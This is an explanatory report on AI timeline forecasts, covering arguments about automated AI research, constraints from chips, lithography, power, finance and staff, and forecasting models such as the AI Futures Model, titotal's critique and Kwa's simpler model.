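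He thinks the same ability will matter more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof that nobody can follow disappoints them. AI companies mainly want recipes that train better models, even if nobody can explain why they work. Working through thousands of unconnected conjectures adds little to mathematics, but the equivalent in AI research would be testing thousands of possible improvements and keeping the ones that work.

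Patel also thinks that many good ideas could come from combining what is already known. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to carry information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. The right combination is easier to recognize afterwards than to pick out from all the plausible ones, but an AI that can test many of them doesn't have to pick correctly the first time.

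Testing is also the weakest point in the comparison with mathematics. A program can check a step of a proof in Lean with very little computing, but finding out whether an idea improves a large model may take thousands of chips for weeks. Having thousands of agents try different approaches, which worked for Navier–Stokes, would take far more computing in AI research. Patel's argument therefore works only if some version of the reply to the computing objection is right.

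Patel has answered several critics, including a reader named Jim in his November replies. Jim uses AI every day at work and objects that he sees nothing like this. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but he claims that narrow progress in AI research leads to general progress. His example is GPT-6, which was better than GPT-3 at nearly every task but still couldn't do most jobs. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated those two models.

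That is a very large claim. GPT-3 came out in 2020, about six years before GPT-6. By Todd's figures, computing grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Fitting six years of this progress into one, with computing still growing only fourfold, would require algorithms to improve about 750,000-fold. At the usual rate, that takes more than 12 years, so research on algorithms would have to go about 12 times as fast as usual, far beyond anything METR measured.

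Cindy Wu, another critic, argues that the hard part is defining what to measure. Once somebody has turned a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat on, most of the work is done. Patel replies that good measures already exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts unseen text in pretraining, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements made for one task tend to spread to others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and developed reasoning models on mathematics and simple programming.

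Wu also doubts that AI can supply the necessary data. Patel cites a study he funded, in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other subjects. This answers Wu's doubt well for pretraining, but is less convincing for messy office work, of which few records exist.

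Epoch's experiment also poses a problem for Patel's forecast. The results of a training method can be measured, yet the two models found only a small part of the gain that humans achieved. A clear score may be necessary for the progress he forecasts, but it wasn't enough for these models. He could reply that AI looked just as weak at research mathematics not long before it became very strong.

### Two forecasts for the next few years

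In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. By an intelligence explosion, they mean one that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

Erdil says the main difference is how much each believes in the software-only feedback loop. He accepts that it could happen, but he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify confidence that a fixed stock of chips and data would support improvement over many orders of magnitude, enough for something like ten years of progress in six months.

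Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 also possible. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly. His forecast applies only if nobody substantially slows the companies down. It also requires both steps to be likely. For example, an 80% chance of full automation in time and a 70% chance that a large acceleration follows give a 56% chance of both. Lowering the chance of acceleration to 25% would give 20%, which is Erdil's estimate.

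Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If an explosion would bring full automation with it, his forecasts imply about a 10% chance of full automation each year until 2029 and only about 4% a year afterwards, which is unusually lopsided. This would make sense for someone who thinks the feedback loop will either start soon, while companies are expanding quickly, or be too weak, in which case full automation would come through slower progress.

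For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop.

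## Computing, chips, power and money up to 2030

Like Erdil, Benjamin Todd thinks the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high over the next few years, but his reason has more to do with factories and budgets than with a feedback loop. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the computing and labour that go into AI to slow around 2030, and the yearly chance of AGI to fall with it.

Suppose somebody is so unsure how much effective compute AGI needs that they think it could be anything from ten to a million times what today's best models used. The probability they should give each year depends on how much of that range companies cover that year. If computing and algorithms each improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, which is nearly a full factor of ten. If computing grows by 50% a year and algorithms improve 1.7-fold, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold, and a factor of ten takes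 about two and a half years. Each year should then get less than half the probability it would get at the faster rate.

This works only if computing remains the main driver of progress. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* treats that assumption separately from the claim that computing will grow fast enough. Someone who thinks AGI requires a new idea can reject the assumption. The years to 2030 would then stand out less as a likely time for AGI, though they would still be somewhat favourable because more chips let researchers test more ideas.

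### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | Epoch AI |
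| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 80,000 Hours |
| OpenAI's staff, from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025 | 1.8 times | 80,000 Hours |

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, mostly because companies have increased their spending 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen 1.5-fold. But training compute can't keep growing twice as fast as chip sales, which it has done partly because the leading developers have been getting a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of all working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing is still growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

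If the two companies started with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled their share of it in absolute terms every year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by about mid-2029. If the total tripled each year, as it did in 2025, they would reach 80% within five years. Either way, their growth must eventually slow to the total's rate, which has itself already fallen. Sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

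Differences in these rates have large effects within a few years. Computing that triples every year grows 81-fold in four years. At 50% a year, it grows only fivefold in that time and takes almost 11 years to grow 81-fold. Better algorithms would make up some of the difference. If they still improved threefold a year while computing grew by 50%, two years of progress at today's pace would take about three years. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage would probably slow that work too. 80,000 Hours therefore estimates that the same progress would take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also stops growing quickly.

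### Chips and the machines that print them

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its best production lines for phone chips, so AI companies could get more chips by taking over those lines. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will use just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That increase would give AI about 1.4 times as many wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, without a new factory. Going from 86% to 100% would multiply the supply by only another 1.2. After that, growth requires new factories, which take two to three years to build. Memory is scarce too, partly because the kind that AI chips use needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory.

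The hardest part of the supply chain to expand may be lithography. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, worked through the consequences in an interview with the podcaster Patel, who is no relation:

1. Making a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's newest chips takes about two million passes of a wafer through an EUV machine.
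2. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so a gigawatt a year needs about three and a half machines.
3. Chipmakers own 250 to 300 machines. ASML makes about 70 a year and might make slightly more than 100 by 2030, for a total of about 700.
4. If all 700 worked on AI chips, they could produce about 200 gigawatts' worth a year, compared with roughly 20 in 2026.

On these figures, lithography allows yearly output to grow tenfold by 2030 but limits growth after that. Adding 100 machines to 600 in a year is 17% growth. 80,000 Hours uses a similar 20% a year from 2029 onwards and adds a 30% yearly improvement in chip efficiency, which gives the 50% growth in the earlier comparison.

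ASML has since raised its plans. In July ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 that year. It would reach that number earlier than Dylan Patel had expected. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is cutting the time to build and test each machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the 2028 increase because it no longer expected to meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030.

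They can afford to pay more. Dylan Patel puts the cost of the three and a half ASML machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips at $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre that holds the chips. But higher spending won't quickly increase the number of specialists who can make the machines' mirrors and lasers, and few of ASML's suppliers had planned for growth on this scale.

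Even a much faster expansion would only soften the slowdown. If ASML increased production by 30% every year until 2030, it would make about 185 machines that year, but the number in use would grow by only about 27%. With the same gain in chip efficiency, computing would grow by about 65% a year. Growth could be higher because newer machines also print faster, which these calculations ignore. But output per machine would have to nearly double every year to restore threefold growth.

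A war over Taiwan would do far more damage. 80,000 Hours expects an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of leading chips, possibly for a couple of years. In February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. Companies could keep using the chips they had, but they couldn't sustain the growth trends.

### Electricity and the people who connect it

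80,000 Hours estimates that, at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take that to 40% and require an enormous number of new power plants.

Dylan Patel thinks supplying power is an easier problem than supplying chips because there are so many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but he tracks 16 that make gas-powered generators, including ship engines and converted aircraft engines. The American grid also has capacity that it needs for only a few hours on the hottest days. With enough batteries to cover those hours, he estimates that data centres could use a further 20% of the grid, or about 200 gigawatts, although the regulations would be difficult. Customers can afford to pay more for power, since by his figures doubling its price would raise the cost of an hour on one of Nvidia's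 older Hopper chips from $1.40 to about $1.50.

The pace of construction so far supports him. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years.

Labour could be a bigger obstacle than fuel. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Builders hope to need fewer workers by having factories, mostly in Asia, assemble whole rows of servers with their power and cooling already connected.

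### Who pays

Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. Epoch AI projected in June that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together invest more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations would bring in. Further growth therefore increasingly depends on lenders and shareholders. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. It cites a projection that data centres will need 156 gigawatts by 2030, which could cost nearly $7 trillion.

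Anthropic's borrowing is the best evidence against an immediate shortage of money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for computing systems based on Google's chips. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, but at 8.5% interest rather than the 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gave similar support to about $15 billion of loans for data centres.

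Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit, and that seems right for the next year or two. But much of this money was available only because suppliers guaranteed their customers' payments. If one large AI company could not make its payments, its suppliers would lose both a customer and the money they had guaranteed, and lenders would probably charge everyone else more.

Sustaining fourfold annual growth would also soon require implausible spending. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's computing, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

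Industry forecasts are well below that. In a second interview from August, *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), the SemiAnalysis founder expects spending of a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. If spending only doubles in those two years, it grows 41% a year. With better chips, the computing it buys grows about 2.1-fold a year, slower than today's 2.5-fold, so budgets could start to slow growth slightly before lithography does.

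### Enough researchers

Because ideas get harder to find, steady progress needs a growing number of researchers, which companies have managed so far. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, found that some companies were at least doubling their staff every year. 80,000 Hours notes that the number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years.

If OpenAI kept growing as it did up to March 2025, it would have about 53,000 employees by spring 2030. Large technology companies employ more people, but relatively few of OpenAI's staff do the research that makes models better, and every competitor is hiring from the same pool. Todd expects growth to continue to the end of the decade and slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then. The supply of researchers is the least well-measured limit, because nobody has a good count of the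 people whose work advances the leading models.

### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Revenue can pay for more chips, and it also gives some idea of how useful AI has become. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue so that customers moving from one to the other don't look like growth. The combined annualized revenue rose 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then went from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

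Todd extends this to $10 trillion, which he thinks would probably require something close to AGI, in the sense of AI that can do most remote work. The time needed to grow 100-fold at a constant yearly factor *g* is

years = log(100) / log(*g*).

At the slower of Todd's two rates, threefold growth a year, revenue would reach $10 trillion in 4.2 years, or about the end of 2030. At 5.5-fold, Todd's figure for 2026 up to September, it would take 2.7 years, until mid-2029. To reach $10 trillion before 2030, revenue would have to grow slightly more than fourfold a year from now on.

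The $10 trillion figure is a rough guess. It is just under a tenth of today's world economy, while white-collar workers earn about a quarter. Companies can take years to adopt a new tool, so AGI could exist well before it earned that much. Very good AI tools could also earn trillions while people still did the work that AI couldn't.

This growth may not last. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, much as ChatGPT did earlier. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023, then only threefold in 2024. A similar slowdown may have begun. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though the reported figures are too uncertain for much confidence. Growth will continue at the current rate only if AI keeps becoming good enough for new kinds of work, which depends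 on how well it can learn messy jobs.

Computing capacity also limits revenue. Dylan Patel says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. At that rate, earning $10 trillion a year would take 200 gigawatts. If the capacity added each year grows by the same percentage annually, from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to his ceiling of 200 in 2030, companies will add only about 175 gigawatts between the start of 2026 and mid-2029. They will need some of that for training. Companies should earn more per megawatt with newer chips, so the fast extrapolation isn't impossible, but it leaves almost no room for delays.

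The growth also depends on investors' confidence. If AI companies' shares fell sharply, customers wouldn't necessarily buy less AI, but raising money would cost the companies more. The largest of them now may need to raise it, because they can no longer count on their own earnings to pay for everything.

Local opposition to data centres is more likely to delay construction than to stop it. A developer who can't get a permit in one state can try another, and Dylan Patel points out that companies are also building quickly in countries such as Malaysia and India. National restrictions in the United States would be more serious, since over 70% of AI data centres are still there.

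### Three futures

Todd gives very rough probabilities for what happens next, assuming nobody imposes a major pause:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, while inputs are still growing quickly. |
| Medium | 30% | It is not here by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but AI is close enough to get there before 2036. |
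| Other, including long | 30% | In the long version, AI gets much better at well-defined tasks but can't do the open-ended work needed to transform the economy, perhaps for decades. |

He says any of these estimates could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so he could put the fast scenario anywhere from 15% to 65%. Such a wide range is reasonable given how little the trends tell us about which scenario is more likely.

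Todd concludes that if AI able to contribute substantially to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028 to 2032, the chance of it arriving in any later year is much lower. His scenarios imply a gentler decline at first. If "fast" means before 2030, a 40% chance over three years is about 16% a year. Half of the remaining 60% falls in the six years from 2030 to 2035, or about 11% a year. Most of that would probably come early, from systems that had nearly succeeded when growth began to slow. So if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, forecasters should move their dates later, but on Todd's numbers it would still have an even chance of arriving within six years.

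## Forecasting models that combine the trends

Todd got his 40% by weighing the trends in his head. Other forecasters write their reasoning as equations and have a computer work out the date. A typical model specifies three things: a quantity that is growing, such as computing or task length; the level it must reach for the milestone; and how its growth will speed up or slow down. Nobody knows any of these exactly, so the forecaster gives a range for each. The computer picks a value from every range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median of those dates becomes the headline forecast.

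The level is usually the hardest part to choose, and early forecasters based it on the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. He later changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated the effective compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain. Its median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

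Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model then added a feedback loop: it divided AI research into many tasks, and research sped up as AI took over some of them. The model gave 2040 with Davidson's original inputs. With newer data on computing and algorithms, the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE, a later model of this kind, gives 2034.

### The model behind AI 2027

By 2025 forecasters had METR's time horizons, which measure what AI can do more directly than a comparison with the brain. The AI Futures Project used them for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, published that April, in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. The research behind its dates is in a supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. It must also be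 cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every research engineer on 5% of its computing. Their first method extends the time horizon:

1. Start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work and Jurkovic six weeks.
3. Double the horizon every four and a half months. In 40% to 45% of simulations, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
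4. Add some months for making the AI fast and cheap, and take off about one because companies have better models than they release.
5. Speed everything up as AI starts to help with the research.

The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a METR set of machine-learning research tasks. It then adds time for what those tasks leave out. Lifland allowed three months for learning to handle very large programs, six for working without ready-made tests, and five and a half for unforeseen problems. Forecasters at FutureSearch used the same method but allowed 18 months for working without tests.

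| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | |
| RE-Bench and the remaining gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The ranges were very wide. In his overall judgement, Lifland gave an 80% chance of a date between 2026 and some time after 2050. The story used 2027 because it was among the most likely single years, but it was nobody's overall median.

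### A curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). His main target was the shrinking doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

4.5 · (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is, so the horizon becomes infinite by early 2029 whatever its starting value. As titotal points out, an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if being one required a horizon of a trillion years.

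Getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that would take just over six years, until spring 2031. With the shrinking doubling times, it would take about three years, until spring 2028. Both dates leave out the other adjustments.

METR had only 11 data points, too few to determine which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, each with three adjustable numbers. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He also found that the supplement displayed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, while the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. When he applied the rule for AI's help with research to earlier years, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%.

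Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that the most important factors can't yet be measured, so a forecaster has to estimate them or leave them out. Lifland still thinks doublings should get easier at some point, since an AI that can do a century of work probably needs few new skills to do a millennium of it. He had already revised the two methods' medians to 2029 and 2030. The project later found another mistake in the code that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way and made the median about nine months too early.

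The central point of titotal's critique is right: the data did not point specifically to 2027, and the forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. But his own illustration is less reassuring than his tone. He drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data, without endorsing any, and five of them reach even Lifland's ten-year horizon by 2035. The sixth levels off below it.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

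In December 2025 the project replaced both methods with one model, which follows AI research through three stages.

**Automating coding.** This stage ends when the automated coder arrives. The model still extends METR's trend, but it makes the time horizon depend on effective compute instead of the date. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if chip production slows and faster if AI speeds up research.

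**Automating research judgement.** This stage ends when AI matches the company's best researcher at what the project calls "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage is short if AI already has good judgement when it masters coding, and long if automated coding mostly leaves more experiments waiting for chips.

At this stage of the model, AI does all the research and improves its own judgement. Better judgement gets more out of each experiment, but ideas also get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before, so the company needs more chips as well as better judgement to reach superintelligence. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter and progress takes off.

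With Lifland's inputs, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method had given January 2027 with shrinking doublings, or September 2028 with steady ones, so the dates moved back by between three and five years. The project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of time-horizon growth and related inputs | 1 year |
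| Less help from AI before it masters coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year item mostly corrects the old model's assumption that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. That assumption ignored how ideas get harder to find. Most of the whole delay came from improvements to the model, and only about seven months came from AI's measured progress falling short of what Lifland's earlier inputs implied.

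Both forecasters then adjusted the model's output. Lifland's inputs gave late 2030 for the automated coder, a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Kokotajlo kept his model's median of late 2029 but widened the range in both directions. He intuitively expected the automated coder sooner but mostly deferred to the model.

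### Did Kokotajlo's date slip to 2034?

Several newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. A Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and the early 2030s, instead of 2027, for AI that codes on its own.

The forecasters had moved their dates back, but by much less than this suggests. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the articles compared the old most likely year with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so part of the "delay" would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind. The articles also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was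 using Lifland's inputs by default, which is probably where 2034 came from.

Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 in his April 2025 forecast and December 2030 in his January 2026 forecast. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to the start of 2035 over the same period. In a comment on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project says it contacted every outlet and only one replied, denying any error.

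### Three months later, earlier dates

By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier rather than later. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gives METR's new measurements as one reason. Both men had assumed that the time horizon doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened this to four months, and Lifland to four and a half.

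After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate if the doublings are steady. So perhaps a third of the shift in his forecast came from a new judgment about what the measurements mean rather than from the measurements themselves.

Partly because this finish line is so uncertain, the August update added two other ways to set it. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extends uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A simplified version by the AI Futures Project needs only three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time left is

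months = *D* · log2((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)),

where *u* is the uplift now, *U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2, 20 and five months. The first row below uses them, counting from August 2026, and each of the other rows changes one number.

| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
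| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | February 2030 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 months | May 2029 |

A fivefold error in the threshold delays the forecast date by only a year, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 21 months, to early 2030. The doubling time is also the least well supported number. It comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 in autumn 2025 and 4 the following April. The first figure is a median from heavy users of the company's coding tool, the second is a different kind of average, and METR gives such answers very little weight. Taken literally, the two figures imply a doubling every two months. The project lengthened this to about three and a half months because one model was unusually good, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

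The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. With one team member's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. The team member lowered this to 60% because the model's forecast seemed overconfident.

### A model with eight inputs

The full AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, and Thomas Kwa of METR thought its results depended too much on one of them. Changing only how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had found a smaller effect with his own inputs in December. Assuming a steady pace of doubling moved his date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if each doubling took four months.

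Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight inputs and took him about 15 hours. It doesn't use time horizons at all. Its main equation is

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1 − β).

*S* is the efficiency of algorithms and *S*′ is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into the rest, so the model divides *L* by one half. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and computing matter, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As effective compute grows, *f* follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

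The date depends heavily on how steep that curve is. Kwa assumes that going from half of the tasks to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. To see roughly how much this matters, suppose AI could do a third of the research in January 2026 and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa's starting rates imply. AI would then reach 99% in early 2029 at the low end of his range, in late 2031 in the middle, and in autumn 2034 at the high end. This ignores the speed-up from automation, which would bring the dates forward, and the slower growth in chips, which would delay them. Kwa's full simulation has a median of 2032.

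He made several assumptions that should delay the date, including that AI never takes over the last few tasks and that its research judgement never becomes a separate source of acceleration. In most simulations, research output still rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. This suggests that extraordinary progress doesn't require the strong feedback loop in Kokotajlo's forecast, as long as automation keeps rising with effective compute.

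Kwa concludes from this that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He defines a wall as growth in computing and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find neither a new design nor anything else worth scaling up. The exception is broad, and Todd already expects part of this, the slower growth in computing and staff.

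### The case for several decades

Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI when he published his forecast in April 2025, disagrees with most of this. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. That milestone is further away than an automated coder, which explains part of the gap between his dates and the others.

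Erdil argues that much of human work lies outside what AI is good at. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the sort of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research did in 2025. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks people find easy can be the hardest for machines, because the brain evolved over a very long time for perception and for acting in a changing world, but not for long division. Erdil therefore expects AI to lose its advantage in speed and cost as it moves into the remaining tasks, many of which involve images, long histories and many steps.

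For the same reason, he doubts that automating AI research would provide a shortcut. A researcher's job includes plenty of messy work besides coding, so he doesn't expect it to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Even if AI could do the job, he thinks a shortage of computing and real-world data would probably keep progress from accelerating. He admits that these arguments "are not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for several months without much more computing. He expects explosive growth eventually, once AI has automated much of the economy and the profits pay for more chips, factories and data. But most remote work would already be automated by then, so this growth can't bring his date forward.

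His second argument is that models will probably need at least as much computing as the brains they replace, because they still learn less efficiently than people. He puts one brain at 10^15 operations per second, which makes about 8 × 10^24 for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, or one 2,000th of that. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2029 and 50% a year afterwards, it reaches the level of all human brains in 2037. Erdil's estimate is 20 years because he assumes slower growth and adds a roughly tenfold margin.

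This argument has two weak points. Most people don't do remote work, so replacing those who do should take much less than the computing power of all humanity. The argument also concerns how many workers AI could replace at once, whereas the LEAP panel's definition of AGI requires only that one such system be on the market. A company could sell that system before there were enough chips to run it for everybody.

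Erdil's economic argument is harder to dismiss. He estimates that remote workers around the world earn about $20 trillion a year, and asks when AI revenue will reach that level. Nvidia's revenue would get there in seven to eight years if it grew at a constant rate, but fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation, it doubled at most twice more in the next 25 years. Erdil thinks the growth rate of AI revenue will fall by about 30% with every doubling. If AI needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year, they would take seven years at a constant rate but 26 with Erdil's slowdown, because each doubling would take 1.43 times as long as the last.

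AI companies' revenue growth has not followed that path so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, then more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but Erdil's forecast extended Nvidia's revenue, and two years of rapid growth don't refute a prediction about the next seven doublings. He also observed in 2025 that revenue had grown only about as fast as the number of chips, at roughly $10,000 a year per Nvidia H100-equivalent chip. If better models bring in much more revenue per chip, his case is weaker, because revenue could then grow faster than the supply of chips.

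### What the equations add

These people disagreed before most of the models existed. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs. Each has since argued in more detail, but Kokotajlo still forecasts an early date and Erdil a late one. Forecasters can still disagree when they use the same model. FutureSearch put its own numbers into the AI 2027 method and got 2032. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch also warns that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

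In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because he says he guessed the inputs without working out where they would lead. But it is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements, because the same few people chose all the inputs and had been publishing dates for years. The project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's result before he settled his own numbers.

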